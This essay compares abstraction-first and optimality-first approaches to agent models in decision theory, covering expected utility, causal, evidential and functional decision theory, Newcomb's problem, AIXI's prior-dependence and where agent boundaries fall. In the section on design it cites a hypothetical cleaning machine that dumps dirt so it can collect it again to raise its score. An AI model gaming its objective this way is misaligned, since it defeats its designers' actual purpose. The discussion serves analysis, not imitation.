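# Agent models in decision theory: settling what is optimal first, or testing where the model holds

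## What an agent model is, and what has to be settled first

An agent model describes a system as choosing the option that is best by some objective. Economists use such models for shoppers and firms, biologists for animals, and computer scientists for programs. Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, studies what "best" means in these models, especially when the outcomes of the options are uncertain.

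One view is that theorists must settle what makes an option the best one before anyone relies on an agent model. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), the independent researcher John Wentworth holds instead that the modeller may stipulate what "best" means, and that the open question is in which situations the resulting model gives correct answers.

### A chess program, described twice

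A chess program is a good running example, as it was for Dennett (1971) in *Intentional Systems*. One way to predict its next move is to follow its code, instruction by instruction. The code is a low-level description, which means it describes the system's parts and workings without mentioning goals. Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. A human opponent did better by working out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expecting the program to play it. "The program picks the move most likely to win" is a high-level model, meaning a simpler description that drops most of the low-level detail. It is also an agent model because it describes the program in terms of options and an objective.

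The shortcut assumes that the machine runs as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move. A blown fuse would violate the first assumption and a badly written endgame routine would violate the second, and nobody could foresee either from the agent model alone. Dennett also lists more ordinary ways a prediction can fail. The opponent may be mistaken about what information the program has, the goals may not single out one best move, or the opponent may be the weaker player and unable to find the move he is trying to predict.

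None of this depends on whether the program "really" wants to win. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, treats the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a natural kind. In their example, one could describe a pocket calculator as choosing to display 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but that would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

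### Objectives, options and policies

An objective is whatever the model takes the system to be pursuing, and decision theorists usually write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The options are the actions among which the system chooses. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If action $A_i$ leads to outcome $O_{ij}$ when the world is in state $S_j$, and state $S_j$ has probability $p(S_j)$, then

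$$EU(A_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\,u(O_{ij})$$

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. The year aboard has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so the rule favours the boat. With these utilities, staying at home becomes the better choice if the chance that the boat is seaworthy drops below about 44%.

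A notion of optimality is a rule that determines which option is best, given an objective, a set of options and what is held fixed when comparing them. What is held fixed is easy to overlook in the boat case, because deciding to go does not change the state of the hull, so the 50% is the same in both rows of the calculation. It becomes a serious problem when other parts of the world depend on how the agent decides, for instance when a second copy of the same program faces the same choice.

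A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation. Russell and Norvig use the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, whose policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. They call this rule the agent function and, in the general case, let it depend on the whole history of observations. They distinguish it from the program that implements it, since different code can produce the same behaviour. Whether the policy is optimal depends on the objective and the environment. If the objective awards one point per clean square per time step, and clean squares stay clean, no policy has a higher expected score. If each move also loses a point, the same policy is poor, because the cleaner keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

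### When a model is valid

A query is a question that someone uses a model to answer. A high-level model is valid for a stated class of queries if it gives exactly or nearly the same answers as the low-level description. Wentworth's 2019 post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* uses his stock example, a street map of New York. The map omits potholes, street widths and water mains, but a person can still use it to find the distance between two landmarks. It is valid for queries about distance but useless for planning road repairs. Similarly, "it picks the move most likely to win" may predict a program's next move very well without helping to predict how hot the processor will run.

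We have to choose beforehand which queries a model should answer. In *Public Static: What is Abstraction?* (2020), Wentworth points out that if we can choose them afterwards, as whatever the model happens to have information about, then anything counts as a high-level model of anything. An agent model has the same defect if someone defends it only by the cases it got right.

There is also a practical difficulty. Checking every query against the low-level description would defeat the purpose of having a simpler model. Wentworth's answer is to ask what matters at a distance. Let $X$ be the low-level details of one part of a system, $f(X)$ the summary that the model keeps, and $Y$ anything not too close to $X$. The summary is good enough if

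$$P[Y \mid X] = P[Y \mid f(X)]$$

that is, if the discarded details would not improve anyone's predictions about $Y$. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuits make no difference to what appears on the screen, except through the two numbers that go in and the one that comes out. Astronomers who predict the sun's path treat other stars as points, on the same grounds. That model breaks down if two stars come close enough for tidal forces to tear them apart, so "the stars are far apart" is its scope condition, a statement of the situations in which the modeller claims that it holds.

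Some queries concern interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a system to see how the rest responds. If a chess program plays its openings from a stored list, the agent model may predict those openings very well until somebody moves a pawn before the game starts.

### Agents inside the world they act on

Every agent model needs a boundary between the agent and its environment. This boundary is often unclear, though it seems obvious in chess, where the program is on one side and the board and opponent are on the other. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems, illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and seeing pixels in response, so the game is a function from actions to results, and "the best action" is the input with the highest score. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of the environment she is trying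 to improve.

Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about, so other parts of it can copy, predict or change her. According to the survey, such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of stuff as everything else. This is awkward for decision theory because Emmy's action is itself a fact about the environment. She will take exactly one action, and it is far from clear what it means for that action to be better than alternatives that never happen in her world.

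### The two views

The optimality-first view holds that we must settle the right notion of optimality before adopting an agent model. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) state it most clearly in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with very capable AI systems. They start from the limits of testing. In a 2002 experiment, a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by mutation and selection) was used to try to evolve an oscillating circuit. In a simulation it would have produced one, but on real hardware it turned tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A system that behaves well in tests may therefore meet situations its makers never imagined, and confidence that it will behave well in them has to come from understanding why its decisions are good.

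They argue that this understanding requires a precise procedure that takes a description of a problem and returns the best available action. Nobody could run such a procedure, but writing it down would show that someone understood the problem. Anyone who cannot state what the best decision is in theory is "probably not ready to construct heuristics" for finding it in practice. The obvious candidate is to compute the expected utility of each action and take the highest, but this doesn't specify which actions are available to a deterministic program that will only ever take one, or what would have happened had it taken another.

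The abstraction-first view starts from the observation that calling a running program an agent already discards most of what is true of it. The loops, function calls and arithmetic go, and what remains is the claim that the output maximises a certain objective at a given input. Wentworth asks when that claim is valid, and he proposes to put questions about validity in the place of three questions about optimality:

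| Question about optimality | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| Is my decision process optimal right now? | Is this agent model valid right now? |
| In what situations does the system perform optimally? | In what situations is the agent model valid? |
| How could we make it perform optimally in more situations? | How could we make the agent model valid in more situations? |

This approach still needs a notion of optimality. "Maximises" has no content until someone says what the options are and what stays fixed between them, and Wentworth says plainly that his approach fixes a notion of optimality upfront, in the definition of the agent model. The abstraction-first view treats that notion as an assumption that may fail in a given situation, whereas the optimality-first view treats it as a standard for what an agent should do. For example, if a modeller stipulates a notion, predicts a move and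 sees the program play another, on the abstraction-first view she has learned that her model does not hold in that position. On the optimality-first view, she has learned that the program chose badly, provided her notion is the right one.

One drawback of stipulating what is optimal is that two notions of optimality can agree on every case tested so far and disagree on a new one. Somebody then has to choose between them, and the earlier tests cannot help. Wentworth acknowledged that the programme was unfinished. He wrote that it looked promising "largely on the basis of pattern-matching", and that he did not yet see why the kind of validity he was examining should matter to the outcome.

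### Which theory has to come first

Wentworth had argued a year earlier, in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, that new decision theories need a theory of abstraction, but a theory of abstraction does not need new decision theories. His reason starts from expected utility, $E[u(x)]$. The expectation comes from the agent's own model of the world, and an embedded agent's model must leave things out because it is smaller than the world. The $x$ stands for a scenario in which the agent takes some action, perhaps one that it will not take. To plan, the agent needs "what if" queries on its model to match "what if" facts about the world, and it has to recognise which parts of the model stand for its own choices. These questions about abstraction arise before anyone can state a decision problem for an embedded agent, so how an agent should treat copies of itself can be addressed later.

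He offered this as an intuition, not a proof, and readers objected in the comments. One thought that the hard, self-referential cases supply constraints that a theory built on easy cases would miss. Another recalled results on games with hidden information, where finding a near-optimal simplification is typically at least as hard as solving the full game. The second objection is weaker than it may seem, because it concerns finding the best simplification, and checking one that somebody has already proposed may be easier.

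The argument shows only that abstraction is needed to pose the problem. It leaves open whether the problem can be solved without settling what "best" means. Neither camp has a satisfactory account of counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if an agent acted otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein write that no satisfactory theory of them exists yet. Wentworth calls defining them the main problem of embedded decision theory and hopes that work on abstraction will yield a definition.

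### Predicting, designing, advising

How much the disagreement matters depends on what the model is for. Dennett noticed that one person can, without contradiction, take different stances towards the same chess computer as its opponent, redesigner or repairman. Thoma distinguishes three uses of decision theory: guiding one's own choices, judging whether someone chose rationally, and predicting or interpreting behaviour. For this dispute, the useful distinction is between predicting, designing and advising.

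The abstraction-first view is strongest for prediction. An opponent who wants to know the program's next move needs only a model that is right about this program in similar positions, not the true theory of rational choice. Brian Weatherson goes further in *The End of Decision Theory*. He says the whole aim of decision theory is to describe how a certain idealised decider decides, because the idealisation helps explain real behaviour. He adds that people should not try to imitate such deciders.

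In design, the case for settling what is optimal first and the case for testing where the model holds are more evenly balanced. Wentworth's third replacement is a designer's question, and an engineer can make real progress on it by finding where the agent model fails and changing the system. But the makeshift radio is also a designer's problem, and a list of situations in which the model has held does not cover the next situation. An agent model can also be valid for a bad design, as it is for a cleaning machine that Russell and Norvig imagine. The machine's objective is the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, and it maximises this by dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again.

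The optimality-first view is more convincing when the purpose is advice. The person with the boat wants to know whether to go, and comparing 110 with 100 answers her question only if expected utility is the right standard for her. Learning whether a model of her as a maximiser is valid would not help her decide. A commenter on Wentworth's 2020 post made the related point that the usual axioms of rational choice are written for a "you" who faces options, while Wentworth was comparing two descriptions of a system from outside.

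A kind of validity test is still useful here. Thoma reports a proposal by the philosopher James Joyce that a person may rationally use a simplified version of her decision problem if she has good reason to believe that the full version would give the same solution. This tests a high-level model on one query, "which option is best?". But the test compares the simplified model with the full decision problem, which already contains a notion of optimality.

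Someone building or judging an agent model faces these questions in a fairly natural order. First she states what counts as optimal, and defends that standard if she means to give advice. Next she draws the boundary, which also fixes the options. Then she compares the model with the system's observed choices and with explanations that don't involve goals, and she intervenes to see whether the model still holds when the situation changes. If it fails, she can narrow the scope condition, revise the model or rebuild the system. It is harder when the system applies the model to itself, because the model's answer then becomes one of the causes of what the system does. Rational choice theory explains social behaviour by treating people and firms as agents of this kind, so how much it can claim for its own models depends on the results of these steps.

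## Settling what counts as optimal before modelling

On the optimality-first view, a modeller must first write down the objective and the options, then choose a rule for working out what would happen under each option and defend it on general grounds. She can then build a program to follow the rule, or judge whether an existing system follows it. Decision theorists disagree mostly about which rule to choose.

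Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an action $a$ in a form that makes this disagreement easy to see:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)\,U(o_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is a possible outcome, $U(o_j)$ is its utility, and $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)$ is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where the agent does $a$. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists can all accept the formula, but they differ over how to construct the hypothetical case.

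### A game against a near-copy

Suppose a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against another program with nearly the same source code. Each must cooperate or defect, and neither can see or influence the other's move. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. The first program's only objective is its own score.

Causal decision theorists hold fixed everything that the choice does not cause. That includes the other program's move, so the other program cooperates with the same probability $q$ whatever the first one does. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$. Defecting is therefore better by $1 + q$, which is always at least 1. This holds even if a causal decision theorist fully expects the near-copy to follow the same reasoning and defect too, because that expectation only makes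 $q$ small.

Evidential decision theorists judge each move by how good it would be to learn that the program had made it. Let $p$ be the probability that the two moves match, and assume it is the same whichever move the program makes. Cooperating is then worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$. Cooperating is better if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the moves match 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so the program should defect.

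Functional decision theorists such as Levinstein and Soares (2020, *Cheating Death in Damascus*) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If both programs compute the same function, their moves are a single variable. Setting it to "cooperate" gives 3 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the program cooperates. It cannot get the 5, because that requires one program to defect while the other cooperates.

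To write the three calculations side by side, let $V$ be the program's score, $A$ its move and $F$ the output of its decision function. The expression $do(X = x)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting $X$ to $x$ and updating only the things that depend on $X$ in a diagram of dependencies.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Cooperate | Defect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $E[V \mid do(A = a)]$ | $3q$ | $1 + 4q$ | Defect |
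| Evidential | $E[V \mid A = a]$ | $3p$ | $5 - 4p$ | Cooperate if $p > 5/7$ |
| Functional | $E[V \mid do(F = a)]$ | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Defecting is best if the other program's move stays the same whatever this one does, and cooperating is best if the two moves change together. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth says that cooperating with a perfect copy is optimal under a different set of possible choices from the one game theorists normally use. The usual model has four possible outcomes, and the functional model has two.

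The values 3 and 1 assume that the programs always match. If a fault flipped the other program's move one time in ten, a functional decision theorist would calculate 2.7 and 1.4, as an evidential one would. The two theories can disagree when an action is evidence of something that does not depend on the decision in any way.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion, a standard example of this. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000. On the standard version of evidential decision theory she should refrain, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion, although refraining doesn't protect her from the cancer. Causal and functional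 decision theorists smoke.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing \$1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the contents are already settled, whereas evidential and functional decision theorists take only the closed one.

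Why would a functional decision theorist smoke but leave the \$1,000? Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor has a model of the agent, and that this model and the agent are like two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. The lesion is not working anything out. They add that even a causal decision theorist treats the two cases differently if she can bind herself in advance. She would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor makes her prediction, since that would cause the box to be full, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke. (Some refined versions of evidential decision theory also recommend smoking, though they then recommend taking both boxes.)

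### Why counting winnings does not settle it

An obvious way to choose between the theories is to compare how well their followers do. Two programs that cooperate with each other score 3 each, and two that defect score 1 each. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument: if taking both boxes is rational, why do the people who do it end up poorer? Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on it. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children because learning the correct theory might make them do worse.

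The causal decision theorist replies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. One-boxers are rich because somebody put a million dollars in front of them, and each would have been \$1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes. One objection in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he first made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is that the result depends on how we measure success. Among people who face a full box, those who take both boxes do better, and the same is true among people who face an empty one. It is also true in the payoff game, where a defector scores 5 instead of 3 against a program that cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one that defects.

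Functional decision theorists do better if we also count the effect of an agent's dispositions on the situations she ends up in. Schwarz accepts that this is sensible to count, for example for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test is how a theory performs across many decision problems, however those problems arose, though he admits that he cannot prove this. So before we can compare the theories by their winnings, we have to decide whether to hold the agent's situation fixed, which is the question that divided the theories to begin with.

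A simulation does not get around this. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had the theories compete directly and reported that functional decision theory also does well on classical problems in game theory. But whoever writes such a simulation decides which games the agents play and against whom. With the payoffs above, cooperators score close to 3 if they mostly meet near-copies of themselves and close to 0 if they mostly meet defectors.

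Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that anyone can design a problem to penalize a particular theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to take the action that comes first alphabetically, and a predictor who pays only people who follow it. To exclude such cases, they restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. A predictor who scans people's brains and punishes causal decision theorists for being causal decision theorists is unfair. Newcomb's predictor is fair on this account because she responds only to her prediction of what the agent will do, regardless of how the agent decides.

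The restriction is reasonable because without it no theory could be better than another. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, points out that functional decision theorists would be worse off under a government that tortured them for their views. A reader answered that one can invent such a government for any theory.

But nobody has managed to define fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and punishes everybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet Fiona is always punished and other people may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares think the right comparison would put a causal decision theorist in a game against a copy of himself, but they have no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory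 into the matching problem for another.

Schwarz's more basic objection is that different decision theorists will read "depends only on" differently. A causal decision theorist will say that her outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the closed box, which she can't control, so the problem is not fair. An evidential decision theorist will read the phrase another way. Schwarz grants that functional decision theory wins in many fair problems on one reading, but he thinks that reading is tailored to the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they still want a simple formal test for fairness.

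MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that appealing to the classic cases begs the question. Causal decision theorists believe that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, and evidential decision theorists believe the same about not smoking. They disagree about how to understand "expected utility", so none of them can use it as a neutral measure.

MacAskill also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to do terribly. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs \$100 to take. A predictor who makes one error in a trillion trillion has left a note saying that she expected the agent to go right and so put the bomb on the left. A functional decision theorist takes the left box, because if her decision function returned "left", the predictor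 would almost certainly have foreseen it and left out the bomb, and the agent would have saved \$100. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, people who know for certain what each option leads to must choose the one with the best outcome.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied in the comments that the description of the case implies things could have gone differently. He would judge a policy by its expected utility before the predictor acts, and by that standard taking the left box saves \$100 at almost no risk. MacAskill holds the agent's knowledge of the bomb fixed when comparing her options, whereas Demski does not. A definition of optimality therefore has to specify the moment from which we evaluate the options and which parts of the world we hold fixed.

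### An ideal agent with no copies

The problems so far have come from copies and predictors. Optimality might be clearer for an agent like Alexei, the video game player, who is outside the world he acts on. *Embedded Agency* uses AIXI as the theoretical model of such an agent. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised program that no computer can run. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

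The prior can give more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, but a description's length depends on the language it is written in (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can simulate any other). This matters little for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act.

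Leike and Hutter begin with a weak standard, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy does. Suppose a rival policy seems to beat yours. At some point the two must choose different actions after the same history. There is a computable environment that produces this history and then gives the maximum reward forever to anyone who takes your action, and nothing to anyone else. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well as your policy in every environment.

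A more demanding standard is to score a policy by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the scorer uses AIXI's own prior. To show how much depends on this, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any ordinary prior mixture of environments $\xi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The new mixture is

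$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can make $\nu$ less credible. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal action whenever $\pi$ has an expected reward above $\varepsilon$ under $\xi$.

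Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI keeps following $\pi$ and is right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. AIXI is still optimal under its own prior, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different one. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible under some prior.

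Leike and Hutter also consider long-run standards. No policy can converge to the best possible behaviour in every computable environment. BayesExp, a policy that adds deliberate exploration, does so in a weaker sense, based on average performance over time. But an agent can meet this weaker standard by walking into a trap where rewards are low and the best remaining policy is simple. It may also have to explore in ways it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. They end by asking what good optimality criteria for generally intelligent agents would be.

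Later work has not removed the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for multi-agent learning, also notes that a bad prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour. It mentions adding exploration as a remedy, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

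Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these artificial priors unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural language would be. One could require a short translation to and from some reference language, but then somebody has to choose the reference language. Better results are available for smaller classes of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly worlds where the agent can always recover from a mistake, a sufficiently far-sighted agent of this kind converges to the best behaviour. This gives some support to the abstraction-first view, because the useful result comes with a scope condition. A defender of the optimality-first view can reply that an agent in the real world may make irreversible mistakes, and that its designer needs to know what "best" means there too.

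### Why designers and advisers need an answer

The best argument for settling optimality first is that a designer cannot decide what to build just by knowing which agent models are valid. Suppose one program makes the causal calculation in the payoff game and another makes the functional one. An agent model can describe either program perfectly if it uses the matching notion of optimality. Testing would confirm that both models are valid, but it would not help a designer choose which program to copy onto two machines.

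The designer could try to avoid the question by looking only at the scores and installing the program that gets 3 against its copy. Schwarz observes that changing what the agent cares about would get the same result. If a causal decision theorist values the other player's score as much as her own, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The total is 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector. Schwarz thinks that a causal agent who cares about others would be a good design for a world like ours, where cases like Newcomb's problem almost never arise. But when the designer prefers 3 to 1, she is still using a standard, which is to judge a program by what happens when she installs it on both machines.

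MacAskill points out that the standard for judging acts may differ from the best procedure for an agent to run. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and does better with rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. He takes causal and evidential decision theory to be standards for acts, and suspects that functional decision theory is mostly an account of which procedure to run. One could then consistently say that defecting is the right act and that it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, a post from July 2026, similarly tries to get past what it calls an impasse by treating the two sides as engaged in different projects.

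If MacAskill is right, a designer needs to settle which decision procedure is best, but may not need to settle which acts are. He warns that the best procedure depends on facts about the world and on the agent's computing power, and will look messier than any of the three theories. This makes it harder to identify in advance.

An adviser cannot postpone the question in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each vote at a cost of \$1,000 and who each receive \$1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If all ten are causal decision theorists and know it, each votes only if she already believes the other nine will. Functional decision theorists who know that they reason alike all vote. If one of the ten asks an adviser whether to vote, the answer may depend on which theory the adviser accepts.

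A further but weaker argument for settling optimality first is that a test needs a hypothesis. It is weaker because a modeller can get a hypothesis by stipulating a notion of optimality. For example, a modeller can use the causal notion to predict that the program will defect, and test that prediction, without believing that the program ought to defect.

### When two programs compute the same function

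The functional calculation gave 3 and 1 because it treated the two programs' moves as one variable. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter about when that is legitimate. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same function if people in the foreign country use it to mark positive numbers. The physical processes are the same under either interpretation, so whether an agent and her predictor run the same algorithm seems to depend on how we interpret them.

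He adds that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. It might only know that Scots tend to take one box and that the English tend to take both. A functional decision theorist would then apparently have to treat the prediction as merely correlated with the choice and take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. And if the smoking lesion were gradually made more complicated until it amounted to a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would reverse the theory's recommendation.

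Schwarz objects to the hypothetical case itself. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it returns "defect" means supposing something mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would give no guidance. It is also unclear whether we can suppose a different output for one problem and keep the function's outputs for other problems the same. Finally, he doubts that probabilities stay coherent under such a supposition, but Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's that assumes they do.

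Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and their formula takes a diagram of the dependencies as an input. They call discovering these dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In its defence, they say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be a necessary truth, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

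Demski replies that other theories have the same difficulty once the agent is a computer program that can prove facts about its own behaviour. He also replies that a related proposal, updateless decision theory, is well defined for single-player games, where it only requires choosing the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior. He grants that this does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts. The game against a near-copy has two players, so his second reply does not cover it.

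The calculators are less of a problem in that game than they first appear. The rules determine which physical output counts as cooperating, so a program that prints its answers in an unusual notation is no harder to interpret. Near-copies are harder. Suppose that the other program's move follows this one's with probability $r$, and that otherwise it cooperates with probability $q$ regardless. Cooperating is then better when

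$$r > \frac{1+q}{3+q}$$

The threshold is 1/3 if $q$ is 0 and 1/2 if $q$ is 1. Setting $r$ to 0 gives the causal recommendation and setting it to 1 gives the functional one. Functional decision theory does not supply the value of $r$. A modeller who thinks a recent patch has made the programs quite different, and puts $r$ at 0.2, will tell the program to defect. One who thinks the patch is irrelevant to this decision, and puts $r$ at 0.9, will tell it to cooperate.

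*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, accepts that functional decision theory is under-defined and proposes more precise variants meant to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz raise. Any such variant has to specify which differences between two programs a modeller may ignore. That is already a question about abstraction, and Wentworth approaches it by asking whether the agent in the model should be one program or both.

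## Deciding what to include in the agent

If two programs are copies of each other, Wentworth draws the boundary around both and treats the pair as one agent. Functional decision theorists also choose for both copies at once, but they start from what an agent should do, while Wentworth starts from what a modeller can safely leave out. An agent model of one program leaves out how the program works and describes only what it does. He argues that this loses relevant information when another part of the world works the same way.

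### A condition on separate parts

Suppose a modeller divides a system into two parts. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be their low-level details, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the summaries that the high-level model keeps. Wentworth's condition is that the details are independent given the summaries:

$$P[L_1, L_2 \mid H_1, H_2] = P[L_1 \mid H_1]\,P[L_2 \mid H_2]$$

*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* uses two distant stars as an example. The details are the churning of the plasma inside each star, and the summary is the star's total mass, momentum and centre-of-mass position. An astronomer who knows both summaries would learn nothing more about one star's plasma by studying the other's.

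We can test this by measuring information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mutual information $I(L_1; L_2)$ is the average amount by which learning one set of details reduces uncertainty about the other. If the condition holds, then

$$I(L_1; L_2 \mid H_1, H_2) = 0$$

so the two sets of details share no information beyond what the summaries already give. A value above zero shows that the model has dropped a connection between the parts.

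The earlier condition required a single part's summary to keep everything relevant to things far away. Wentworth proves in *Public Static* that if every part's summary does this, parts that are far enough apart are independent given their summaries.

He also describes a three-step check. Suppose the astronomer has low-level data about star 1 and wants to know what they imply about star 2. First, she uses the data to work out the mass, momentum and position of star 1. She then uses the high-level model to work out what these imply about the same properties of star 2. Finally, she updates her beliefs about the plasma in star 2 to fit. If the condition holds, she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had reasoned directly from the details of one star to those of the other. Someone who predicts solar flares should therefore get no help from flares on other stars, except through those stars'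 masses, momenta and positions.

A reader asked Wentworth why it would matter if two distant stars happened to be identical. He answered that coincidences are harmless, like two dice showing the same number. The model breaks down only if the details are systematically correlated, given the modeller's information.

The modeller also decides which parts count as far apart. According to *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, an earlier post in the same series, "nearby" can mean close in space, in time or in a diagram of which variables influence which. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the streets at each end separately, given the highway and a rough arrival time. But it is easy to misjudge which parts are far apart. A reader of that post brought up row hammer, a fault in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows.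 One program can then alter another's data without using any of its official inputs.

### Two copies of one program

Suppose someone picks one of four programs at random and installs it on two machines, where it plays the prisoner's dilemma against itself. Programs A and B compute one function, which returns "cooperate", and programs C and D compute another, which returns "defect". Identifying the program takes 2 bits, and identifying the function takes 1. The agent model includes only the function, so it omits the bit that distinguishes A from B, or C from D.

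If the modeller draws the boundary around one copy, the condition fails. Once she knows the function, she still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first copy's code, and reading the second copy's code would remove it. The two codes therefore share 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information given the function.

The three-step check fails in the same way. If she reads the first copy's code and finds program A, she can conclude directly that the second copy is also program A. If she uses the summaries instead, she infers from "program A" that the first copy cooperates, then that the second copy cooperates, and so gives A and B a 50% chance each of being the second copy's program.

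A boundary around both copies avoids this fault because the copies are no longer separate parts. Wentworth also puts the source code inside the boundary, which is necessary because a file left outside would share the same bit with the pair. By the same reasoning, the boundary should include a Newcomb predictor who has a copy of the agent's code and, strictly speaking, even the memory of a programmer who knows the code by heart. The modeller can exclude the programmer's memory by declaring that she has no queries about it, but then she needs a reason to care about queries about the other copy's code.

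The result also depends on what the modeller knows. If she already knows that both machines run program A, she learns nothing from either copy, so the shared information is 0 bits and a boundary around one copy passes. Wentworth avoids this by treating the code as a variable that could have been different. He suggests thinking of two organisms of the same species, where one's genome contains information about the other's. However, both agents in the problem he starts from know the full setup, so it is unclear whose uncertainty the extra bit measures.

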